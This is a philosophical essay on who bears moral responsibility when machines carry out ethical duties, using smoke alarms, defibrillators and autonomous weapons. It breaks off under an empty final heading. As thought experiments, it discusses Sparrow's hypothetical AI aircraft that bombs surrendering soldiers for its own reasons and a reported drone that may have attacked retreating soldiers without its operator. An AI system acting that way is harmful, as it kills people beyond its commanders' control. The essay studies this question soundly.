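# Who is morally responsible when a machine without moral understanding carries out an ethical duty

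## What it means to hand a moral duty to a machine

A smoke alarm does a job that would otherwise fall to a person, who would have to stay awake and rouse the others if the house caught fire. People and institutions routinely hand moral duties to machines, including duties to rescue, to drive safely, to warn of danger, and to work out correctly what someone owes. The machine does not understand why the work matters. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who deserves credit when things go well and who is to blame, or has to pay, when they go badly.

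Suppose a landlord has fitted the alarm, it goes off at three in the morning, and the family gets out. Three questions about that night are easy to confuse. The first is whether the duty was done. It was, because somebody owed the family a warning and the family got one. The second is who did it, which is harder to answer because the alarm made the noise, but the landlord had bought it and was asleep across town. The third is who would have had to answer for it if the alarm had stayed silent. That might have been the manufacturer, the landlord, or a tenant who had removed the battery. Answering the first two questions does not settle the third.

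Those three people have roles that recur with every machine of this kind. A developer builds the system (the manufacturer), a deployer puts it to use for others (the landlord), and an operator runs or supervises it (the tenant, who is supposed to press the test button now and then). One firm can fill all three roles. In what follows, delegation means giving another person or a machine a task to perform, whether or not responsibility for the task is passed on too.

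### Which duties a machine can discharge

Discharging a duty means doing what it requires, so that one no longer owes it. Whether a machine can do that depends on what the duty requires, and contract law offers a useful distinction. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, which requires trying as hard as a reasonable person of the same kind would in the same circumstances. According to Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, which duty a contract creates depends on its wording, its price and other terms, how risky the result normally is to achieve, and how far the other party can influence the performance. By these factors, it is natural to think the landlord owes the tenants a working alarm, since fitting one is not risky. Keeping them safe from fire depends a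 good deal on luck and on the tenants' own candles, so there the landlord plausibly owes only reasonable care.

A machine can fulfill a duty to bring about a result without understanding it. For example, if a landlord has a duty to make sure a loud noise sounds when there is smoke, a smoke alarm can fulfill that duty.

Duties of care are less straightforward, because an alarm does not take care of anyone. The landlord can take care by choosing a decent model, testing it and replacing it when it gets old. The machine is then part of how a person fulfils the duty, but the outcome does not show whether they fulfilled it. If the alarm fails through a fault that no inspection would have found, the landlord has still taken care, even though the family had no warning. A landlord who ignored two years of complaints was careless even if the alarm happened to work on the night and everybody lived.

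Other duties require a particular person's attitude or presence. If a company's system sends ten thousand customers a message containing the word "sorry" but nobody at the company regrets anything, nobody has apologised. (A machine can carry an apology that a person means, as a letter can.) Someone who promised to be at a funeral does not keep the promise by sending a robot with a screen. Contract law has a similar limit. Under North Carolina's statute on sales contracts, *Delegation of performance; assignment of rights*, a party may perform through a delegate unless the other side has a substantial interest in having the original promisor do the work. According to an older treatise on contracts, *Assignment Of Duties*, somebody else can perform a duty if, and only if, the duty outlives the person who owes it. An executor can deliver coal that a dead man owed, but cannot take over his agreement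 to give a relative a home. By that test, the landlord's duty to keep the alarms working passes to his estate, but a duty to apologise ends when the person who owes the apology dies.

Many real duties have several parts, and a machine may be able to help with only some of them. Parents who leave a baby monitor running owe the child a quick response to trouble, reasonable watchfulness, and some company. The monitor can alert them to trouble and help them keep watch, but it can't keep the child company.

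In contract law, according to *Assignment Of Duties*, performance by a delegate counts as performance by the person who originally owed it, and that person stays liable if the work is wrong. LibreTexts' *Delegation of Duties* describes an exception in which the person who is owed the duty agrees to accept the delegate instead and release the original debtor. A human delegate can make a promise to perform that the other parties can enforce. A smoke alarm cannot, so a landlord who delegates to one has, if anything, less chance of shedding the duty than a landlord who hires a night watchman. These rules are for bargains, and a duty to pull a stranger out of a canal is not a bargain, so they cannot settle the moral question. They do offer a sensible default, which is that delegating the work does not by itself transfer the duty.

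### Machines that do not weigh moral reasons

A moral reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, such as the fact that someone will get hurt. A non-reasoning system is one that acts without weighing moral reasons as reasons. It may follow fixed rules or learned patterns, and it may reason well about other things. A smoke alarm is a clear example because it reacts to particles in a small chamber and would sound the same in an empty house.

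The philosopher James Moor drew up the best-known classification of ethical machines in 2006, and restated it a year later, in Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). It has four kinds:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety, in their design. Cockpit alarms that warn of the approaching ground belong here, as do cash machines that must pay out the right amount. So does the smoke alarm.
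- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Impact agents and implicit agents are non-reasoning systems, and full agents are not. Explicit agents are harder to classify. Moor describes them as acting from ethics and not merely according to it, which sounds like weighing moral reasons. Yet Moor's own summary allows that an explicit agent may only act as if it had general principles. Such a machine would count as explicit for Moor but might still be a non-reasoning system. This did not much bother Moor, who argued that a chess program plays good chess without being conscious of anything, and that what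 matters is that it takes in the right information and processes it acceptably. That is a fair reply if the question is whether a machine would be useful for distributing disaster relief, but a weaker one if the question is whom to blame, since blame depends on more than how well the machine performs.

Explicit agents were still science fiction when Moor returned to the subject in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) argues that most current AI, from self-driving cars to content filters, is still better seen as implicit, because its good behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints. That seems about right for cars, but it fits language models badly, since much of how they handle moral questions comes from training rather than a list of prohibitions.

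Language models in 2026 reason well about many subjects, including moral philosophy. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), the leading models can handle the major systems of moral and political philosophy well enough to pass a graduate examination, and can identify what matters morally in a case that is new to them. Zhu and Lazar (2026) measured part of this ability in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* Philosophers had written marking schemes for a set of moral dilemmas, listing the considerations a good analysis should cover. The study had models write their own schemes for 100 of the same dilemmas, and those of three frontier models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed.

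So the case for calling these models non-reasoning should not rest on the idea that they are bad at ethics. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether the models respond to moral reasons or only produce the text that such a response would produce. Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This suggests that the exercise measures how much a model has absorbed about what people consider morally relevant, which is different from responding to it.

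Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on tests for moral competence, distinguishes it from moral performance. Performance is giving appropriate answers, while competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. May told UAB Reporter (2026) that current systems lack moral competence, though future ones might have it. An agent that responds to reasons should change its answer when, and only when, the reasons change. Lying to one's spouse, for example, is usually wrong but usually fine to protect a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. There is evidence that models fail both parts of this test. May and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports the opposite fault, that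 models responded in almost the same way to six morally distinct dilemmas. It also found that some models made choices that did not match their lofty justifications.

Not everyone reads the evidence this way. *Artificial Persons* says the models are more consistent than typical human subjects when the framing changes. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), they arguably already respond to reasons to some degree, since an agent does not have to be perfectly rational to do so. This last point is persuasive because people also change their answers when the wording changes and produce lofty justifications after the fact, yet nobody concludes that they never act for reasons. The description "non-reasoning" is therefore contested for the most capable language models, though not for a smoke alarm or a program that applies a fixed formula.

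### What it takes to be responsible, and the ways of being so

Most accounts hold a person morally responsible only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or could have known, what their action might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds a third condition, that the person was free to choose, which philosophers argue about most. A landlord who could not have discovered that the alarm was faulty fails the knowledge condition, while a tenant who knew it was faulty but could neither reach it nor get anyone to come fails the control condition. Whether a machine could ever meet these conditions is a separate dispute. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the common view that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

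Machines make it harder for people to meet the conditions for moral responsibility. This can create a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets those conditions. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the term covers several problems, because "responsible" has several meanings.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it can go missing |
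|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Explaining official actions to a public forum | A government agency relies on a private contractor's system that outsiders cannot examine |
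| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals before anything goes wrong | Engineers or managers look only at a product's technical benefits |

Both kinds of accountability are forms of answerability, which means owing others an explanation of what happened and why, whether or not one is to blame. A landlord may be blameless for an alarm that failed to sound and still owe the tenants an account of when anyone last tested it.

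In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) objects that grouping these problems together is confusing. The original worry was a mismatch between how much responsibility there seems to be and how much anyone can fairly bear, and fixing the other problems could leave that mismatch unchanged. Software that explains itself, for example, might improve public accountability without helping a victim who wants redress. Da Silva may well be right about the label, but the practical disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also say that the gaps have different causes and that better explanations will not close all of them.

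They also insist that responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Bureaucracies and companies have always been able to spread responsibility for a wrong across so many people that no individual deserves much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Da Silva repeats a well-known example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. An official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Ordinary software that does not learn can have the same effect. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated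 claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because she saw so many and most were harmless, so she missed the one that mattered. On Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account, learning adds opacity and unpredictability, which make the knowledge and control conditions even harder to satisfy.

Legal liability, an obligation to compensate for harm, is a separate matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating "who pays?" as if it answered "who is responsible?". A wealthy company can pay and carry on as before, and a liability rule does not cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody. The law has two main ways of deciding who bears the cost of a fire. Negligence makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires no proof of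 fault. Suppose a batch of smoke alarms fails because of a slow chemical change in the sensor that no test available to the manufacturer could have revealed. In negligence, the manufacturer owes the family nothing because it took reasonable care. Under a pure rule of strict liability it must pay, but the payment is not evidence that anybody there did anything wrong.

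## The defibrillator: a machine that carries out a rescue

An automated external defibrillator (AED) does part of a rescue itself, whereas a smoke alarm leaves the rescue to people. AEDs are kept on the wall in stations, gyms and offices, and give an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping. People with no medical training can use one because the device determines whether a shock would help.

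Congress set out the medical background in the United States Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Most cardiac arrests come from ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. A shock can end this rhythm, but it doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole, or a flat line), and it can harm a heart that is beating normally. Most passers-by can't tell these rhythms apart, so someone or something else has to.

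### How the device decides

The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the pads pick up the heart's electrical signal. According to Philips (2017), which makes these devices, the software removes interference, analyzes the shape of the waves and outputs a shock or no-shock decision. It checks for ventricular fibrillation or rapid ventricular tachycardia, a very fast beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers.

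If the software finds either rhythm, the device charges and the bystander can press the shock button. Fully automatic models give the shock themselves. If the software finds neither rhythm, the bystander goes back to chest compressions until the next check, usually two minutes later. The bystander can choose not to press the button when a shock is advised, but pressing it at any other time does nothing.

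Compressions disturb the signal, so they normally have to stop while the device checks the rhythm. This is a problem because many patients slip back into fibrillation soon after the first shock. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) describes a device that analyses the rhythm for 16 seconds while compressions continue. If the rhythm looks shockable and at least a minute has passed, the bystander pauses compressions and the device checks again for five seconds on a clean signal.

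The American Heart Association recommends minimum levels of accuracy, which a Philips manual lists by rhythm:

| Heart rhythm | Correct decision | How often the device should get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | More than 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | More than 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | More than 99% |
| Asystole | No shock | More than 95% |
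| Other rhythms that a shock would not help | No shock | More than 95% |

The people who chose these numbers made a moral judgement, which the device applies. They would accept almost one missed fibrillation in ten, but hardly any shocks to a healthy heart. Presumably they thought that a needless shock might do damage at once, while the device would check a missed rhythm again two minutes later.

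The thresholds apply to clean recordings of a single rhythm, as *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* explains, and real emergencies are messier. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) examined 3,448 rhythms from cardiac arrests in Boston between 1995 and 1997. Only two errors led to a shock that the patient should not have had, but just 81.0% of the shockable rhythms got a shock. The device caused 55 of the 130 missed shocks and the operator caused 70, with five unclear, so the device alone missed roughly 8% of shockable rhythms.

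Later results are better. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 3,310 defibrillator analyses from 2012 to 2014. The devices detected 99% of clear fibrillation and correctly advised no shock for 98% of the rhythms that needed none. Errors occurred in about 4% of analyses, and 72% of them were due to the operator or the circumstances. Operators did not give an advised shock on 33 occasions and pressed the off button on eight others. The Paris device that Didon and colleagues studied detected 94.9% of fibrillation, including checks made during compressions, though some of the authors work for its manufacturer.

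The software makes more mistakes with unusual hearts. In a study of children, *Automated external defibrillator*, it missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms, seven of which were either very faint fibrillation or rapid tachycardia. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, report a shock given in error. A 47-year-old man's lower chambers had stopped beating, and the device shocked him after misclassifying the small waves from his upper chambers as ventricular fibrillation.

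### Who rescued the patient

Suppose a man collapses in a gym. A woman who has never met him takes the defibrillator off the wall, follows the instructions and presses the button, and he lives. The gym's owner bought the device, and a team of engineers designed it. Asking who made the difference doesn't help, because the man would probably have died if any one of them hadn't acted.

The natural answer is that the woman rescued him. She could have walked away, and she acted in order to save him. If she had thrown a lifebelt to a drowning man, nobody would say that the lifebelt had rescued him.

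Unlike a lifebelt, a defibrillator makes a diagnosis. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, tightened its rules on defibrillators, one commenter objected to the word "diagnose" and said that the devices merely sense certain rhythms. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2015) that they do have diagnostic functions, since they interpret the signal and assess whether to give a shock. So the woman relied on a diagnosis that she could not have made or checked. The rescue is still hers, just as someone who gives chest compressions on instructions from an emergency call handler has rescued somebody while relying on another person's expertise.

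The owner and the engineers deserve separate credit for enabling a stranger to carry out the rescue. An engineer may have contributed to thousands of rescues without hearing about any of them. The owner may have done more than the law required, since the federal statute on defibrillators does not oblige anyone to install one.

"Nobody" is a better answer when there is no bystander. A defibrillator implanted in a patient's chest can shock him out of fibrillation while he is alone and asleep. A surgeon and a manufacturer made that possible, but it sounds odd to say that either of them rescued him that night, so perhaps he was saved without a rescuer.

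### Whether the machine needs the right reasons

In each of these cases a machine helps determine whether someone lives, but it doesn't care about them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that this matters. Writing about autonomous weapons, they conclude that there is something wrong with giving machines life-or-death decisions, even if the machines decide as well as people do. Their argument is roughly that whoever makes such a decision should make it for the right reasons, and that acting for a reason means treating some fact as counting in favour of what one does. That takes an attitude something like a belief, which they argue machines don't have.

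Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of hatred. Most people would object to an army that sent him, even if a decent soldier would have fired the same shots. Purves and colleagues think the objection could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

If the argument covers every life-or-death decision, it also counts against putting a defibrillator in a gym, which is hard to believe. A person in cardiac arrest needs the rescue to succeed. We might think less of a lifeguard who rescues swimmers only for the wages, but that lifeguard has still done what a lifeguard owes them.

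Purves and colleagues could reply that the defibrillator does not make a moral decision. They make a similar point about driverless cars, whose advantage over human drivers they attribute to fewer factual and practical mistakes. By the time the pads are on, the woman in the gym has already decided that the man should live if possible. The device only has to determine whether the trace shows fibrillation, which is a question of fact. This reply seems right, but it narrows the argument, because a machine's lack of reasons is then a problem only if there is still a moral choice to make, however high the stakes. If two people collapsed beside a single defibrillator, somebody would have to choose between them, and leaving that choice to the device would be troubling.

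The argument also has critics in its original setting, the debate over autonomous weapons. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that it is unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, and argues that a machine that cannot act for bad reasons is preferable to a person who might. This applies fairly well to rescue. A bystander might hesitate because the man on the floor is filthy or smells of drink, while the software responds only to the signal from his heart. But a bystander has to fetch the device, so prejudice can cause harm before the software has anything to analyse.

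Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offer a way to call the machine's actions good without crediting it with reasons. On their account of "mind-less morality", something can be a moral agent, a source of good or evil, without free will, mental states or responsibility. It must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features of the system that an observer has chosen to look at. The observer then sets a threshold on those features. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

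An ordinary defibrillator responds to its surroundings and can test itself on a schedule, but it does not rewrite its own rules. The Paris device starts analysing during compressions only after it has recommended a shock. Someone who could see only its behaviour might think its rule had changed, but the code would show one fixed rule with two stages. So the device could be a moral agent for that observer but not for someone who could read the code.

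The test of good and evil also fits defibrillators badly. If the threshold is "never shock a patient who doesn't need it", the device in Hulleman and colleagues' report was evil, which seems too harsh for a machine that misread some small waves. One could instead set the threshold on the error rate, as the American Heart Association does. That gives a more sensible verdict, but it applies to a model of defibrillator, not to what one device did to one man.

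Floridi and Sanders are persuasive on the narrower point that an action can be good or bad whatever produced it. That is enough to show that a machine can carry out a duty that requires only a result. They set responsibility aside, so they leave open who deserves thanks for the rescue. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The designer of a defibrillator with fixed rules cannot avoid responsibility on those grounds.

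### Less credit, but not more blame

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that when machines take over people's work, those people can be left with good results that they did too little to achieve. They call this an achievement gap. It mirrors the responsibility gap, except that the outcome is good and nobody deserves the credit for it. Purves and colleagues had already noticed a similar "merit gap" and thought it much less serious than having nobody to blame.

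*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* replies that the threat to achievement is real but that talk of "gaps" relies on ambiguous concepts. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that some gaps may appear, from a strong version, that automation may reduce the opportunities for achievement overall. Defibrillators may support the weak version, because a paramedic who can read a heart trace has less use for that skill when the software reads it. The strong version looks wrong here, because an untrained person in a gym can now do something that used to require a professional.

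Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, make a related claim about people who use AI to produce text and images. They argue that a person deserves little credit for a good essay from a language model, because getting it took little skill or effort, but still deserves blame for carelessly publishing a model's harmful falsehoods, because a person can be careless without any skill or effort.

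The woman in the gym deserves plenty of credit for stepping forward when others might have stood and watched, though none for reading the heart rhythm. If the device had wrongly advised a shock, she would deserve hardly any blame. Unlike a person who can read an essay before publishing it, she had no way of checking the advice and no time to look for one.

The asymmetry between praise and blame fits the gym's owner much better. Few people thank an owner for keeping the defibrillator's battery charged, but many would blame the owner if it was flat.

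### Who has to answer for a failure

American law treats users and owners in much the same way. The Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000 added a section to the United States Code, *Liability regarding emergency use of automated external defibrillators* (2000), that gives immunity from civil liability to anyone who uses a defibrillator, or tries to, on a person who appears to be having a life-threatening emergency. The immunity does not cover gross negligence or worse misconduct, health professionals acting in the course of their jobs, or hospitals whose staff use the device at work.

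Whoever acquired the device, such as the gym's owner, is also immune unless the harm came from a failure to maintain and test the device, to tell the local emergency services where it was, or to train staff who could be expected to use it. The federal immunity does not apply where a state has given the same class of people its own immunity, as Florida has in Florida Statutes' *Cardiac Arrest Survival Act; immunity from civil liability* (2004).

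Congress gave as its reasons that sudden cardiac arrest was killing more than 700 people a day in the United States, that each minute's delay cut the chance of survival by 10%, and that up to 30% of victims could survive with an immediate response. A bystander who stops to think about lawsuits delays the rescue, and an owner who worries about them may never buy a defibrillator. Congress therefore found that limiting liability "may encourage" people to use the devices and so save lives, though it gave no figures for how many people the fear of being sued had put off. The sponsor of a similar bill in Alaska also hoped to make the devices more widely available, according to the Alaska Legislature's *Sponsor Statement SB 160, Civil Liability for Defibrillator Use*.

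The design of the device makes this immunity easier to defend. Congress noted that defibrillators are safe even when untrained people use them, because the user cannot give a shock until the device's analysis shows that one is needed. Zijlstra and colleagues found that most human errors after a device had advised a shock were failures to deliver it, and the threat of a lawsuit seems unlikely to prevent such failures.

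The Act's immunity does not cover manufacturers, so a family could still sue one over a flaw in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. Failure reports and recalls suggested that such flaws were common. According to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2015), the FDA received about 72,000 reports of failures between January 2005 and September 2014. Manufacturers carried out 111 recalls from 2005 onwards, affecting more than two million devices. One of the causes was poor control over components from outside suppliers.

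The FDA responded in 2015 by requiring premarket approval for defibrillators. Until then, a manufacturer could sell a new model after showing that it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers must now give the FDA evidence that a device is safe and effective and a full description of how they make it. They must also submit later changes that affect safety. Manufacturers had never reported many of the changes that led to the recalls, because the old process did not require them to.

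Several commenters objected that users often caused the failures by letting batteries expire or skipping the regular checks. The FDA agreed that training and maintenance matter, but said its review had concentrated on problems of design and manufacture. Others pointed out that many of the reports involved failed self-tests, not failed rescues. That is a fair point, since self-tests are meant to find faults before a device is needed. The FDA replied that some of those faults revealed serious quality problems that could leave a device useless in an emergency. It also conceded that it could not calculate a failure rate, because it did not have complete figures for how many defibrillators were in circulation. The RAPS headline *High Failure Rate for AEDs Prompts FDA Change* therefore goes beyond the evidence.

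Premarket approval may also protect manufacturers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks state-law claims that a device should have been safer than the version the FDA approved, although a family can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. The 2015 order therefore made manufacturers more accountable to the FDA before a sale, but it probably also made it harder for a family to win compensation afterwards.

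## Autonomous weapons: the argument that nobody is responsible

When a defibrillator fails, the cause is usually its design, its upkeep or the person using it, so someone can be held responsible. Some philosophers think this will change as machines become more autonomous, because a machine might do something terrible even though the people who built, maintained and used it all did so properly. Their standard example is a weapon that picks its own targets.

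Autonomous weapons may already exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) cites a United Nations panel on Libya, which reported that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. The argument that nobody is responsible for a machine's actions is older than this drone and began with civilian machines.

### Matthias on machines that learn

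The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects candles to explode. The instructions, whether written or generally understood, tell operators what to expect, which gives them control and therefore responsibility.

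Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents that are no one's fault.

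Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to estimate how hard the ground ahead will be to cross. It falls into a hole again, but the technician did not send it there. The programmer can point out that the method was sensible, the code was correct, and the vehicle chose its route partly from records it had gathered on Mars.

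Matthias's other main example is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually settle at the best possible level, but cannot predict what one lift will do on a given morning. Some mistakes are also unavoidable, because learning by trial and error means trying some things that turn out badly.

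Matthias concluded that society cannot realistically do without these machines, so it must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. The argument is most convincing for machines that keep learning after delivery. If the software stops learning before delivery, the manufacturer can at least test the version people will use. Even then, Matthias points out, nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has learned, so testers can only try inputs and observe the outputs.

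### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew the opposite practical conclusion. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The system has full knowledge of the situation, makes no targeting error, and is not confused about its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for who should face the charge when an AI directs the attack.

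Sparrow first considers the programmers, and accepts that they are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever sends it up anyway has taken on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

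Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does. It would also be odd to treat autonomy as a kind of inaccuracy, when armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to be more accurate. So the more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

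That leaves the machine. To be responsible is to be a fitting target for praise or blame, and so for reward or punishment. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Armies want robots so that nobody on their own side has to die, and sending a moral person to war in place of a soldier would defeat that purpose.

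Sparrow argues that a machine can be independent enough to clear its commander of blame without being able to take the blame itself. He compares such a machine to a child soldier. Children in combat make their own decisions, and the adults who send them do not fully control them, yet the children do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robots to stay in this position, somewhere between a tool and a person, for the foreseeable future.

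Responsibility matters to Sparrow because he thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and the laws of war would achieve little if there were nobody to prosecute. An army that uses autonomous weapons must therefore wrong either the victims, by leaving nobody responsible, or an officer, by punishing them for something they could not control. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

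Sparrow admits that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link. A pilot who fires because the software has marked another aircraft as hostile also relies on a judgement the pilot did not make.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments look roughly like this:

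1. A person is responsible for a killing only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. No human being had control over this killing or could foresee it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible for it.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for it.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible. The fourth makes this a gap, since nobody is responsible for an avalanche either, and people don't find that troubling. Sparrow adds that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves this gap when it kills.

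Sparrow claims that in his case, even an investigator who knew everything would find nobody to blame. This is a stronger claim than that the culprit is hard to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum and will never learn who dropped it, even though somebody did. Sparrow's case also differs from the problem of many hands, where there are people who deserve some blame.

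Premise 3 is the hardest to attack, at least for weapons that anyone could build soon. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees with Sparrow that a being can be responsible only if other people's reactions can affect it, and adds that this is not enough. A dog can feel pain, but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

### What a commander can foresee

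Whether premises 1 and 2 are true depends on what "foresee it" means. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist is to blame even without foreseeing that particular collision, because the driver knows that drunk driving kills people. So premise 1 is false if it requires foresight of the exact event. It is plausible if it requires only foresight of that kind of harm, but then premise 2 is doubtful, because an officer who launches an aircraft that selects its own targets can foresee that it may attack the wrong one.

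The argument that nobody is responsible assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Himmelreich (2019) rejects this assumption in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, on the grounds that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. That is surely right about ordinary cases. The officer decides whether the aircraft flies, and could ground it on a day when the enemy looks likely to surrender. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) complains that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when they are supposed to occur. If knowingly running a risk is enough for responsibility, gaps will occur much less often than Matthias and Sparrow suggest.

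Matthias anticipates part of this objection in a footnote, which concedes that people can predict the behaviour of lifts statistically. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with the question of responsibility. That is true of statistics, but responsibility has never required a guarantee. Suppose tests show that the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in a thousand. A commander who orders two hundred missions then has about an 18% chance of causing at least one such attack. The commander cannot know which mission it will be, but knows roughly what risk the army is taking, and an artillery officer knows no more than that.

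Sparrow's point about smart weapons does not change this. An aircraft can be far more accurate than artillery and still have a known way of failing. Its accuracy may make the risk easier to defend, but the officer still took that risk.

The critics need some limit on how vaguely a person can foresee a harm and still be responsible for it. Parents know that children sometimes grow up to commit crimes, but nobody thinks this makes the parents responsible. If an officer could foresee only that a machine which makes choices might make a bad one, the officer would be in much the same position. There is usually a stronger case for holding the officer responsible, however. Unlike the parent of a grown child, the officer decides to send an armed machine to a particular place at a particular time, and can ask the people who tested it what it tends to get wrong.

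The comparison with child soldiers also helps the critics more than Sparrow acknowledges. People severely blame the adults who send children into battle. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. It did not convict him of each killing the children carried out. A commander who sends out a dangerous machine could likewise be guilty of using it.

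Sparrow could still insist on one difference. A pilot who deliberately bombs forty surrendering soldiers deserves blame for forty murders, while an officer who carelessly sends up an aircraft that does the same thing deserves the lesser blame for carelessness, even though just as many people are dead. Da Silva took this mismatch to be the original worry. And if the officer was careful, the tests were good and the mission was worth the small risk, it is hard to see what anyone did wrong.

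### Whether somebody has to be to blame

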